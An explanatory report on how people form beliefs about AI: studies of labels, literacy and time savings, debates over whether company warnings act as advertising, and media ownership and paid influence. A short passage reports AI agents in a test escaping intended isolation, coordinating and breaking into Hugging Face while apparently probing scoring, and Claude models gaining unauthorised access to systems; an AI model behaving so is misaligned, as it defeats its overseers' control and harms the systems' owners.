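Calling a product "AI" can raise buyers' expectations and still put them off. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which people thought a system was more complex and competent when researchers called it "AI" instead of "computer", but in some uses also less fair and less trustworthy.

In a 2024 study in the *Journal of Hospitality Marketing & Management*, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu showed US adults descriptions of products and services, such as a smart television, with or without the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less willing to buy, which the researchers traced to lower emotional trust. The effect was stronger for purchases that people considered risky. The study measured intentions instead of actual sales, and hundreds of millions of people have adopted chatbots that are openly described as AI. The result probably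 reflects reactions to an AI label on a television more than demand for AI itself.

People who understand less about what AI is and how it works are generally more open to using it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) reports this pattern, based on a comparison of countries and a series of studies of individuals.

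Tully and her co-authors found that beliefs about AI's capability did not explain why people with lower AI literacy are more receptive to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need a human, such as writing a poem. The link between lower literacy and receptivity weakened for tasks that people don't regard as distinctively human. Most of the promotional videos that Zhu and colleagues studied make AI seem mysterious, which may appeal most to the viewers who understand AI least.

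Tully and her co-authors point out that teaching people how AI works could make it less appealing to them. Ordinary use may not have that effect, because it teaches people little about how the systems work. In the Searchlight Institute's survey, regular chatbot users were no better than anyone else at saying what a chatbot does when it answers a question.

### Saving time on small jobs

Speed should be easy to judge from experience, since anyone can time a task. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reported three studies with a total of 2,691 US participants. The tasks were ones people could do in under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a paragraph.

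In one study, 498 people could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help with tasks. They used it on 47% of the tasks, whereas a separate group had predicted 33%. On the easiest versions, they used it 38% of the time, compared with a predicted 20%. Almost nobody predicted using AI for a sum like 27 + 56, but many people did.

Another study compared predicted times with the times of people whom the researchers had assigned at random to work with or without the chatbot.

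| Average time per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed accurately but misjudged the chatbot's. On the easy versions, AI slowed them from about 60 seconds to 70. They spent an average of 49 seconds writing the request, even though 41% of requests were pasted from the instructions, and 38 seconds dealing with the answer.

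The remaining study, with 592 people, tested whether experience helps. Some people did two tasks with the chatbot and others did two without it. Everyone then did two easy tasks and chose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it used it on 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone. This is probably because people who do a task with a chatbot don't find out how long it would have taken without one.

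These results do not show that people overrate what AI can do, because GPT-4o can add two numbers and people misjudged how long it takes to ask. The chatbot also had a small benefit that the times leave out. Yu and colleagues discarded 4.7% of the unaided answers as wrong or poor, but only 2.3% of the assisted ones. They compared only group averages and did not check any individual's forecast against that person's own results, although 307 of the 600 people who predicted times also did the tasks in the other group. The gap is also weak evidence about work that takes hours, where an assistant could save far more time.

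Experience can mislead people about longer work too. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 19%, yet the developers estimated afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, because the tools were from early 2025 and today's are much better. The developers' error is harder to dismiss, because they were professionals judging their own work.

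### Answers that people don't check

AI is increasingly part of products that people already use, where they may not think they are testing it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most treated it as a search engine that summarises its results, which was close to the truth. Copilot's on-screen messages about what it was searching for encouraged this view.

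The students knew that chatbots invent things, and many said they would check anything important. But they took the links beside an answer as proof that the answer was reliable, usually without opening them. One student who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme did open a link, and found a training course, named after sage and thyme, on talking to people in distress. When Copilot gave a poor answer, students often blamed their own wording. Both habits help users keep a good opinion of the product, because they miss mistakes they could have found by opening the links and blame themselves for some of the poor answers they do notice.

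The group was small, mostly young women at one university, and they used an older model. Their idea of AI was also narrow. Several thought of social media feeds as "algorithms", so they were puzzled when asked how Instagram might use AI. Years of using those feeds had therefore taught them little about what they called AI.

People's expectations may also affect how they judge an AI's answer. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 129 students in China two passages arguing about the same subject, one written by a student and the other by a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Without being told which was which, about 90% of readers guessed correctly. On average, readers scored the student's reasoning higher.

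Readers found evidence for their own opinions in the same two texts, one by an AI and one by a student. Those who preferred the AI passage praised its clear structure and believed its invented research references were real. Those who preferred the student's passage overlooked its digressions and dismissed the logical structure of the AI's.

Cun and colleagues conclude that existing views of AI's logic influenced the ratings, and a follow-up questionnaire with 233 students did find a link between the two. But students gave their views of AI after reading the passages, so a weak passage could have lowered their opinion of AI. Students who scored the AI passage higher also had, on average, a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 versus 3.76 on a six-point scale). The columns may have been mislabelled, but as printed they run against the researchers' conclusion.

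### Giving up after one failure

Using AI can also lead people to underestimate it. Seymour and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to overestimate AI agents' abilities compared with their own, but underestimated agents that failed early on. Users also tended to treat AI as having one general intelligence, and to decide that a chatbot either can or can't do something. Someone who thinks this way will expect little from a chatbot at chess or tax law after seeing it misread a clock, although AI's abilities are too uneven to support that inference.

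Underrating AI may last longer than overrating it, because people who expect too much keep using the system and running into its mistakes, even if they miss many. People who give up stop seeing new evidence, while the systems keep improving.

The experiments suggest that using AI is likely to correct a belief when it gives people a clear reason to doubt that belief. Many people who had heard that a chatbot would deceive them stopped believing it after talking to the chatbot. Use did little to change the minds of people who believed that a chatbot cared, that a fake AI was helping them or that asking a chatbot to do a sum saved time, because they had no clear sign that they were wrong. But most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and someone who uses an assistant at work every day for a year has many more chances to learn of its mistakes, often from a colleague or customer who notices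 them first.

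## Do warnings about dangerous AI work as advertising?

When a company calls its own AI dangerous, it also tells people that the AI is powerful. Critics therefore call such warnings advertising, and say they encourage governments to write rules that suit large companies. The usual word for this is "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, defines it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about a technology.

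That definition fits outside critics, such as a campaigner whose warning that AI can read people's emotions helps persuade the public that it can. People soon applied the idea to the companies too. In June 2023 Vinsel appeared in an episode of VICE's *CYBER* (2023) titled "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all".

### How a warning could sell a product

A warning makes a product look good only if the danger comes from an ability that customers want. This is often the case with AI, since a model that can break into computers can also test their defences. Warnings about biased or invented answers don't help sales, because they describe a product that works badly. The Wire Science suggests that executives might also prefer to talk about catastrophe because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the harms AI already causes.

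The argument about rules depends on fixed costs. Suppose a government requires every AI developer to hold a licence that costs $5 million a year in tests and paperwork. That cost is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The large company might welcome the licence because it keeps the start-up out.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists other ways companies could gain from talk of extinction. Executives can dominate the debate about regulation, calling for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell now. Questions about copyright and surveillance get less attention, and investors who believe that AI will be extremely powerful put in more money. News organisations also benefit, and academics and campaigners who repeat the talk may help the companies without meaning to.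 According to Eye magazine, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue in their book *The AI Con* that "doomers" add to the hype as much as "boosters" do.

None of this shows that a particular warning is false. A smoke-alarm company that warns about house fires is probably sincere and certainly right, and it also sells more alarms. An AI company's warning raises three separate questions: whether the company believes it, whether it is true and whether it brings in money. Critics often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

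The term "criti-hype" also assumes that the company's claims are exaggerated. In 2024, *To Be, Or Not To Be?* complained that critics were building their case on a magical, all-powerful version of AI that did not exist. That complaint remains fair for software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, but it applies less well to leading language models, which have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* makes a related criticism from the left. It accepts that there is plenty of hype, but argues that dismissing AI as a con, and its doomsayers as advertisers, is dangerously inadequate while people are losing their jobs to AI.

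### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages, but released only a version about 8% of the full model's size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this decision to "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not read much like an advert. It admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects. OpenAI said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision, and that other researchers could probably build their own. The company had no product to sell at the time, but it did need staff and money. The announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs, and five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion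 in the company.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, a Cornell University team had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the version half its size scored 6.72, and OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. A research centre had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

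Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, doubted that GPT-2 deserved the fanfare, MIT Technology Review reported in the summer of 2019. He was probably right about GPT-2. But the misuses OpenAI listed that year were a good forecast for later models, and the company has since banned propagandists from ChatGPT for doing much of what it described. The warning was early, as many AI researchers' predictions about useful abilities have been.

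### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers.

The timing gave critics good reason to suspect an ulterior motive. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep its general-purpose systems out of the strictest category of the planned AI Act. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes this practice of publicly asking for rules while privately seeking exemptions.

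However, the executives were only some of the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, was a university professor. Neither was selling a chatbot. A warning from independent scientists can still help companies, but the scientists' involvement makes it harder to explain the warning as a marketing plan.

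The fear of dangerous AI is also much older than the companies that now warn about it. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than any human would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Some of the people who founded OpenAI half a century later had read such arguments.

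*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk against the charge that he warns about AI to increase sales. Two years before critics first made this accusation, Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. The donation is some evidence that he was sincere, but his warnings may still have benefited him commercially. The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI can't settle whether the danger is real, because it gave no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen.

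### A model too dangerous to sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Outsiders could check much of this warning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described flaws the model had found that programmers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any computer running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. For flaws that were still open, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from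 a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that gives the same code. Anthropic could therefore prove later that it had known about a flaw in April, without revealing the flaw to attackers in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Willison (2026), an independent developer, agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. But Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, placed Anthropic's announcement somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution, after people in the industry told him that the model was good and useful but "not magical".

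Anthropic also stood to gain commercially. It offered partners up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 for every million tokens (words or word fragments) a customer sends to the model and $125 for every million the model writes. The warning therefore served as an introduction to some of the world's richest customers. A company might also prefer to start with 50 customers if its model is expensive to run.

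The clearest sign of a sales benefit came two months later. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described it as "a Mythos-class model made safe for general use" (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Releases a Safer Version of Its ‘Too Dangerous’ Mythos AI*). The name Mythos, which in April had stood for a model too risky to sell, was now a mark of quality. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class once it had better safeguards, so the release did not break its word. But months of coverage about the danger had made the name famous, and the company used it to promote the new model.

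The name Mythos annoyed some people. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), on the blog On my Om, the technology writer Om Malik points out that a mythos was a story that the Greeks received rather than verified. He accuses Anthropic of asking people to accept its claims the same way, without tests or figures. This is unfair to the April announcement, which contained both. It better describes the essay Malik quotes, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI a "rite of passage" that would "test who we are as a species", a claim that can't be verified.

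Regulation also did not turn out as the critics' argument would predict. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic shut off access to it and to Mythos 5, the stronger version for vetted organisations. The Trump administration had put export controls on both, much as it would on weapons. According to Techdirt, the administration acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted it to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Newer Fable models were on sale by the autumn, but a company that has spent two months explaining how dangerous its model is will find it hard to argue that the government is overreacting.

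### Gravestones at the World Cup

On 9 July 2026 Anthropic published a film called *There's hope in hard questions*, which it ran as an advert during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. The film opens with a burning house. Members of the public ask whether AI can be trusted and what work will mean if AI takes most jobs. One voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to rows of gravestones. Halfway through, people begin to ask hopeful questions, such as whether AI could cure diseases or make them better teachers.

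In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic says it surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears, and promises to report publicly on what it does about them. Unlike the Mythos announcement, the film makes no claim about what Claude can do. It presents Anthropic as the company that worries about the right things, so it advertises the company's character more than its product.

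Many viewers were not persuaded by Anthropic's ad. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a viral post that mocked the ad's gravestones and quotes Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, as saying "i thought this was satire". TechRadar called the reactions mixed. One commenter quoted in Fast Company's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* objected that the gloom in the ad's first half is Anthropic's business model.

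Fast Company's Jeff Beer thinks AI brands struggle to find the right tone, because a cheerful advert trivialises serious concerns and a serious one looks dishonest from a company that is building the technology as fast as it can. Anthropic's February adverts, which made fun of OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT, did much better than its July film and won a top prize at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Neither campaign provides much evidence of whether warnings about danger help sell AI, because people who complain online about an advert may not be typical viewers, and there are no published figures for the July film's effect on Claude's sales.

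### Unpopular warnings

The AI industry is unhappy with the results of several years of warnings about dangerous AI, which suggests that the warnings are not good advertising. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by August, executives thought a more cheerful message could win the public over.

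Some of their opponents agree that the warnings have hurt public opinion of AI. In *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026), J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the US consumer group Public Citizen, writes that executives told people for years that AI would take their jobs and might threaten their existence, then seemed surprised that people were not enthusiastic. But Branch also blames layoffs, the use of artists' work without permission and two decades of harm from social media. The investor Mark Cuban, quoted by Fast Company, puts more weight on jobs and data centres. Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and no survey has separated the effect of the warnings from that of other causes.

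Companies may have hoped that talk of danger would make them look serious and powerful, but misjudged how the public would react. The unpopularity of AI is therefore better evidence about whether warnings work as advertising than about why executives give them.

Investors and business customers may react differently from the public, since the same warning can frighten voters and attract investors. Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that whenever a new catastrophe is announced, he can't tell whether it is real or whether a company is about to sell shares. He published this in October 2026, and Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month.

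### When the warnings come true

Jones lists years of warnings about jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and says none of it has come to pass. That was no longer true when he wrote it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

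The Wire Science had argued that there was no obvious path from a program that predicts the next word to one that could form hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it. The OpenAI agents escaped their containment without any apparent hostility, and seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The incidents support warnings that companies may temporarily lose control of their agents. They are much weaker support for a forecast of human extinction, which would require permanent loss of control and far more capable agents.

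Jones's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence behind the numbers. He describes a safety researcher at Anthropic who estimated a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. Journalists repeated the figure, he says, and seldom asked how the researcher had arrived at it. He also describes a colleague who had left the company over the same fear. The resignation suggests that the colleague was sincere, since people who resign normally give up their salary, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

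Jones thinks AI systems could help to build biological weapons or attack power and water supplies, but he worries that constant exaggeration leaves people unable to recognise a serious warning. If he is right, companies that exaggerate make the public less safe from real dangers.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested two predictions of the critics' argument. One is that warnings about catastrophe distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments, and Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

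*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI generally adds to another. It points out that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to be defending people who warn about it.

The experiments tested how individuals respond to reading five headlines, but critics are often talking about institutions, which have less time to consider several issues. A person can worry about both extinction and copyright, while a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction has to hold its copyright hearing another day. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives an example from European law. Early drafts of the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition concentrated on mass manipulation, which the technology could not achieve. Campaigners had to steer the debate back to harms such as the use of emotion recognition in hiring. They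 succeeded, so the distraction was temporary.

The other prediction is that warnings make AI look more capable. The headlines Hoes and Gilardi tested raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the texts about AI's dangers that Hou and colleagues tested did not clearly raise forecasts of how well AI would do skilled jobs. People may therefore come to see AI as more destructive without expecting it to be a better doctor, which would not help a company sell software to hospitals.

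Warnings of extinction are also a poor way to get the public to demand rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in message tests that such arguments mobilised people least. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives.

All of these studies used members of the public, but much of what the critics allege is about people choosing a supplier for a bank, deciding whether to invest or drafting a law. To test the sales argument properly, researchers could show purchasing managers the announcement of a model like Mythos, with and without the passages about danger, and ask how much they would pay for the model.

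## Who owns and funds the channels through which people hear about AI?

Some of the people who have gained most from AI also own news outlets or social networks, and AI companies pay publishers, influencers, universities and a few of their critics. The payment amounts are often secret. There is much less evidence that owners or funders have changed what outlets report about AI.

### How concentrated the money is

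About 100 of the 500 people on Bloomberg's index of the world's richest made their money in technology. Their combined wealth grew by $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Gestión's *Auge de la IA dispara las fortunas tecnológicas a niveles nunca vistos* (2026), and nine of the ten richest people owed their fortunes to US technology companies. People on the list from other industries lost a combined $62 billion, according to 杨's *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱*, a Chinese report on the same index. Elon Musk gained $310 billion, about 40% of the list's net increase. Not all of this came from AI, since Musk's companies also make cars and rockets.

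AI fortunes can also shrink quickly. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres for AI companies. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) ranked him the second-richest man in the world, with $286.5 billion, thanks to his 40% share of Oracle. Investors then grew nervous about how much Oracle was borrowing, and by the autumn of 2026 his fortune was $196 billion smaller than a year earlier. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Oracle’s Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires* that he dropped out of the top ten that November. An owner whose wealth depends this heavily on investors' confidence in AI has a personal reason to care how people talk about it.

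Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He therefore has the final say over Meta's AI models and over Facebook and Instagram, where many people come across news about AI.

### Outlets whose owners have a stake in AI

| Channel | Who controls it | Owner's interest in AI | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN, a daily talk show | OpenAI, since April 2026 | Makes ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
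| CBS News | The Ellison family, since August 2025 | Large stake in Oracle | $8 billion for the whole of Paramount |
| CNN | The Ellison family, since October 2026 | Large stake in Oracle | $81 billion for the whole of Warner Bros. Discovery |
| X, formerly Twitter | Elon Musk, since October 2022 | Runs xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok | $44 billion |
| The Washington Post | Jeff Bezos, since 2013 | Founded Amazon, which sells AI services and has invested in Anthropic | $250 million |

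An outlet's owner can influence its coverage, but showing that they have done so requires further evidence, such as an order to drop a story, or coverage that changed after a takeover while rival outlets' coverage did not.

#### TBPN

TBPN is a three-hour live show about technology and business, styled like a sports broadcast. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, come from start-ups rather than journalism, and they bang a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds. When it was sold, the show had only about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, but Michigan Public (2026) notes that they included founders, wealthy investors and executives.

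The price OpenAI paid for TBPN makes little sense as an investment in advertising. TBPN expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), and the news site Semafor cites a reported price in the "low hundreds of millions". Even $100 million would be 20 times that revenue, and OpenAI planned to wind down the advertising business. The hosts no longer have to please advertisers, but they now depend on a single company, OpenAI, which they also cover.

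In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. It also said that the show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and that it wanted the team's help with communications and marketing. The people who cover OpenAI on the show therefore also help promote the company. Lehane told Semafor that the promise of independence is part of the sale agreement, but OpenAI did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how strong the promise is.

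Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* describes TBPN's analysis as close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. It quotes Hays as saying, in response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, that fear creates "an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem".

That coverage of its owner's worst security failure is friendly, but it doesn't prove that the owner interfered. The show was friendly to technology companies before the sale, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company years earlier. Other shows are similarly friendly without being owned by an AI company. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, which responded to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic with an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups, produces its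 own podcast. Researchers could test OpenAI's influence by comparing TBPN's episodes from before and after April 2026 with those of similar shows.

A better-documented attempt to influence an interview came from a company's publicist rather than an owner. *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI publicist cut into a podcast interview as Altman faced a question about a woman who killed herself after talking to ChatGPT.

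#### CBS and CNN

Larry Ellison's son David runs Skydance, which bought Paramount, the owner of CBS, in 2025. The company acquired CNN in October 2026 when it completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. *CNN now has a new owner* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that David Ellison promised "complete" editorial independence and that CNN kept its editor-in-chief, Mark Thompson. Investment funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments are also investing heavily in AI, were to hold large, indirect, non-voting stakes.

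Twelve US states had tried to block the purchase. To settle with them, the company agreed to set up a News Editorial Independence Board within 180 days. Its five members must be active or retired journalists with at least ten years' experience. They will write guiding principles for both networks, monitor ethical standards and resolve disputes between staff and corporate managers. For example, the board could rule on a reporter's complaint that managers had softened a story about Oracle's data centres.

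The board's weakness is that its members will be appointed by and report to the company's directors, chaired by David Ellison. Colorado and Washington joined the wider settlement but refused to sign the part about the board. Connecticut's attorney general had wanted the company to give up both networks.

Most concern about the Ellisons is over politics, not AI, and nobody has shown that the family interfered with a story about AI. The family is close to President Trump, who barred CNN from the White House in September. *David Ellison's CNN Challenge Is Already Here* (Katz, 2026) describes Ellison attending a state dinner there while CNN's reporters were still fighting for access. Journalists have told NPR, the US public radio network, that they fear pressure on their coverage (Folkenflik and Elliott, 2026, *CNN is getting new owners with close ties to Trump*).

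J. Christopher Hamilton of Syracuse University told Grantham-Philips that owners can exert influence in subtler ways than telling an editor what to cover. An editor who expects trouble over a story about Oracle may choose another subject, and nobody outside the newsroom would know.

#### X and the Washington Post

Musk merged X with xAI in 2025, and SpaceX later absorbed both, so one company now owns a chatbot and a social network where people discuss it. Musk has changed what X's users see. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that X's engineers had multiplied the reach of his posts by 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk is among the most quoted people in AI news, so such a boost would also spread his views on AI, though it isn't clear how long the boost lasted.

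Grok has also received instructions that favoured its owner. In February 2025 users found that xAI had told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI manager said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction concerned Musk's reputation rather than what AI can do, but people now ask chatbots about AI too, and a developer could change those answers in the same way.

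Bezos has openly intervened in the Washington Post's opinion pages. He stopped the newspaper from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024, and in 2025 he told the opinion section to defend "personal liberties and free markets". The case closest to AI came in October 2025, when NPR reported that a Post editorial had urged the city of Washington to speed up approval of self-driving cars without disclosing a conflict of interest. Amazon owns Zoox, which planned to run self-driving cars there. NPR did not show that Bezos had ordered the editorial.

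### Adverts for the industry

AI companies used to advertise mainly what their products could do, but in 2026 some also advertised themselves. A one-minute Meta film assured viewers that the "future is for everyone" (Wilkins, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*), and Anthropic ran a film about hard questions the same month. These films carry the company's name, so viewers can at least see who paid for them.

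Other adverts carry names that make it much harder for viewers to tell who paid for them. Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the non-profit would pay for adverts promoting the industry's legislative goals, chiefly federal rather than state regulation. Its spending is called "dark money" because it does not have to name its donors, but journalists have linked it to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

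In the late summer of 2026, Build American AI began campaigning for data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars", with no exact figure disclosed. The group's argument is about jobs, investment and American leadership. People could accept it without changing their view of how capable AI is, so the campaign is aimed at attitudes rather than beliefs about capability.

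Some industry-backed adverts don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one for a Republican candidate, from an affiliate of Leading the Future, that referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China".

### Paid posts and the links that exposed them

Many people hear about AI from people they follow online, whose opinions may seem more sincere than adverts. WIRED reported, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's technological rise is a threat. The influencers were encouraged to mention risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

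In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* documented a larger operation. For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X had shared links to articles in at least two dozen campaigns about AI. The marketing firm Urban Legend apparently ran the campaigns. Most posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. One was labelled an advert and named Build American AI.

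Urban Legend's payment system exposed its campaigns. The firm pays influencers for results, such as clicks, sign-ups or donations, so it has to count how many each influencer brings in. An influencer's shortened link usually sends readers through an address at mycreator.studio before they reach the article. That address contains a code for the influencer and the campaign. The redirect is almost instant, so readers don't notice it, but anyone who traces the link step by step can see it.

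The investigator, Philip Dowdell, connected mycreator.studio to Urban Legend in two ways. In 2021, links from a web address that WIRED identified the next year as Urban Legend's were already passing through mycreator.studio. Many of the newer links also led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts that used the system, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI.

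Some of the promoted articles were probably adverts too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. A reader could follow a paid post to a paid article and mistake the article for independent support.

There is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, but weaker evidence about who paid for them. The links identify the influencer and the campaign but not the client. Several campaigns favoured Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, but Dowdell did not show that Nvidia had ordered them. Model Republic therefore writes that the influencers were "likely" paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

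The posts also did not represent the whole industry's views. The most common themes were support for the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke". Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. The articles contained more about which AI companies the American right disliked than about what any AI system could do.

Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog but also campaigns, with aims that include countering "corporate propaganda". It has a reason to look harder for hidden money on the industry's side than on its own. However, the evidence in Model Republic's November investigation is unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow a link and Model Republic published its data. That makes it more convincing than an earlier report from January, *Right-wing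 pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), which relied on similar wording in posts by more than a dozen influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced chips from China. People who agree with each other often copy each other's wording without being paid.

Critics of the industry have also had covert support. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that joined the American debate about data centres while concealing who was behind it. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if people suspect that foreigners are stirring up opposition to them, but it acknowledged that such operations build on beliefs people already sincerely hold.

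### Payments to publishers

AI companies pay news publishers for permission to train models on their articles or show those articles in chatbots' answers. The companies rarely publish the terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its own parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year.

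Amazon's payment is about 1% of the New York Times's annual revenue, but most of it is profit because providing the articles costs the newspaper little. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission. It therefore has a financial interest both in AI companies paying for news and in winning the lawsuit.

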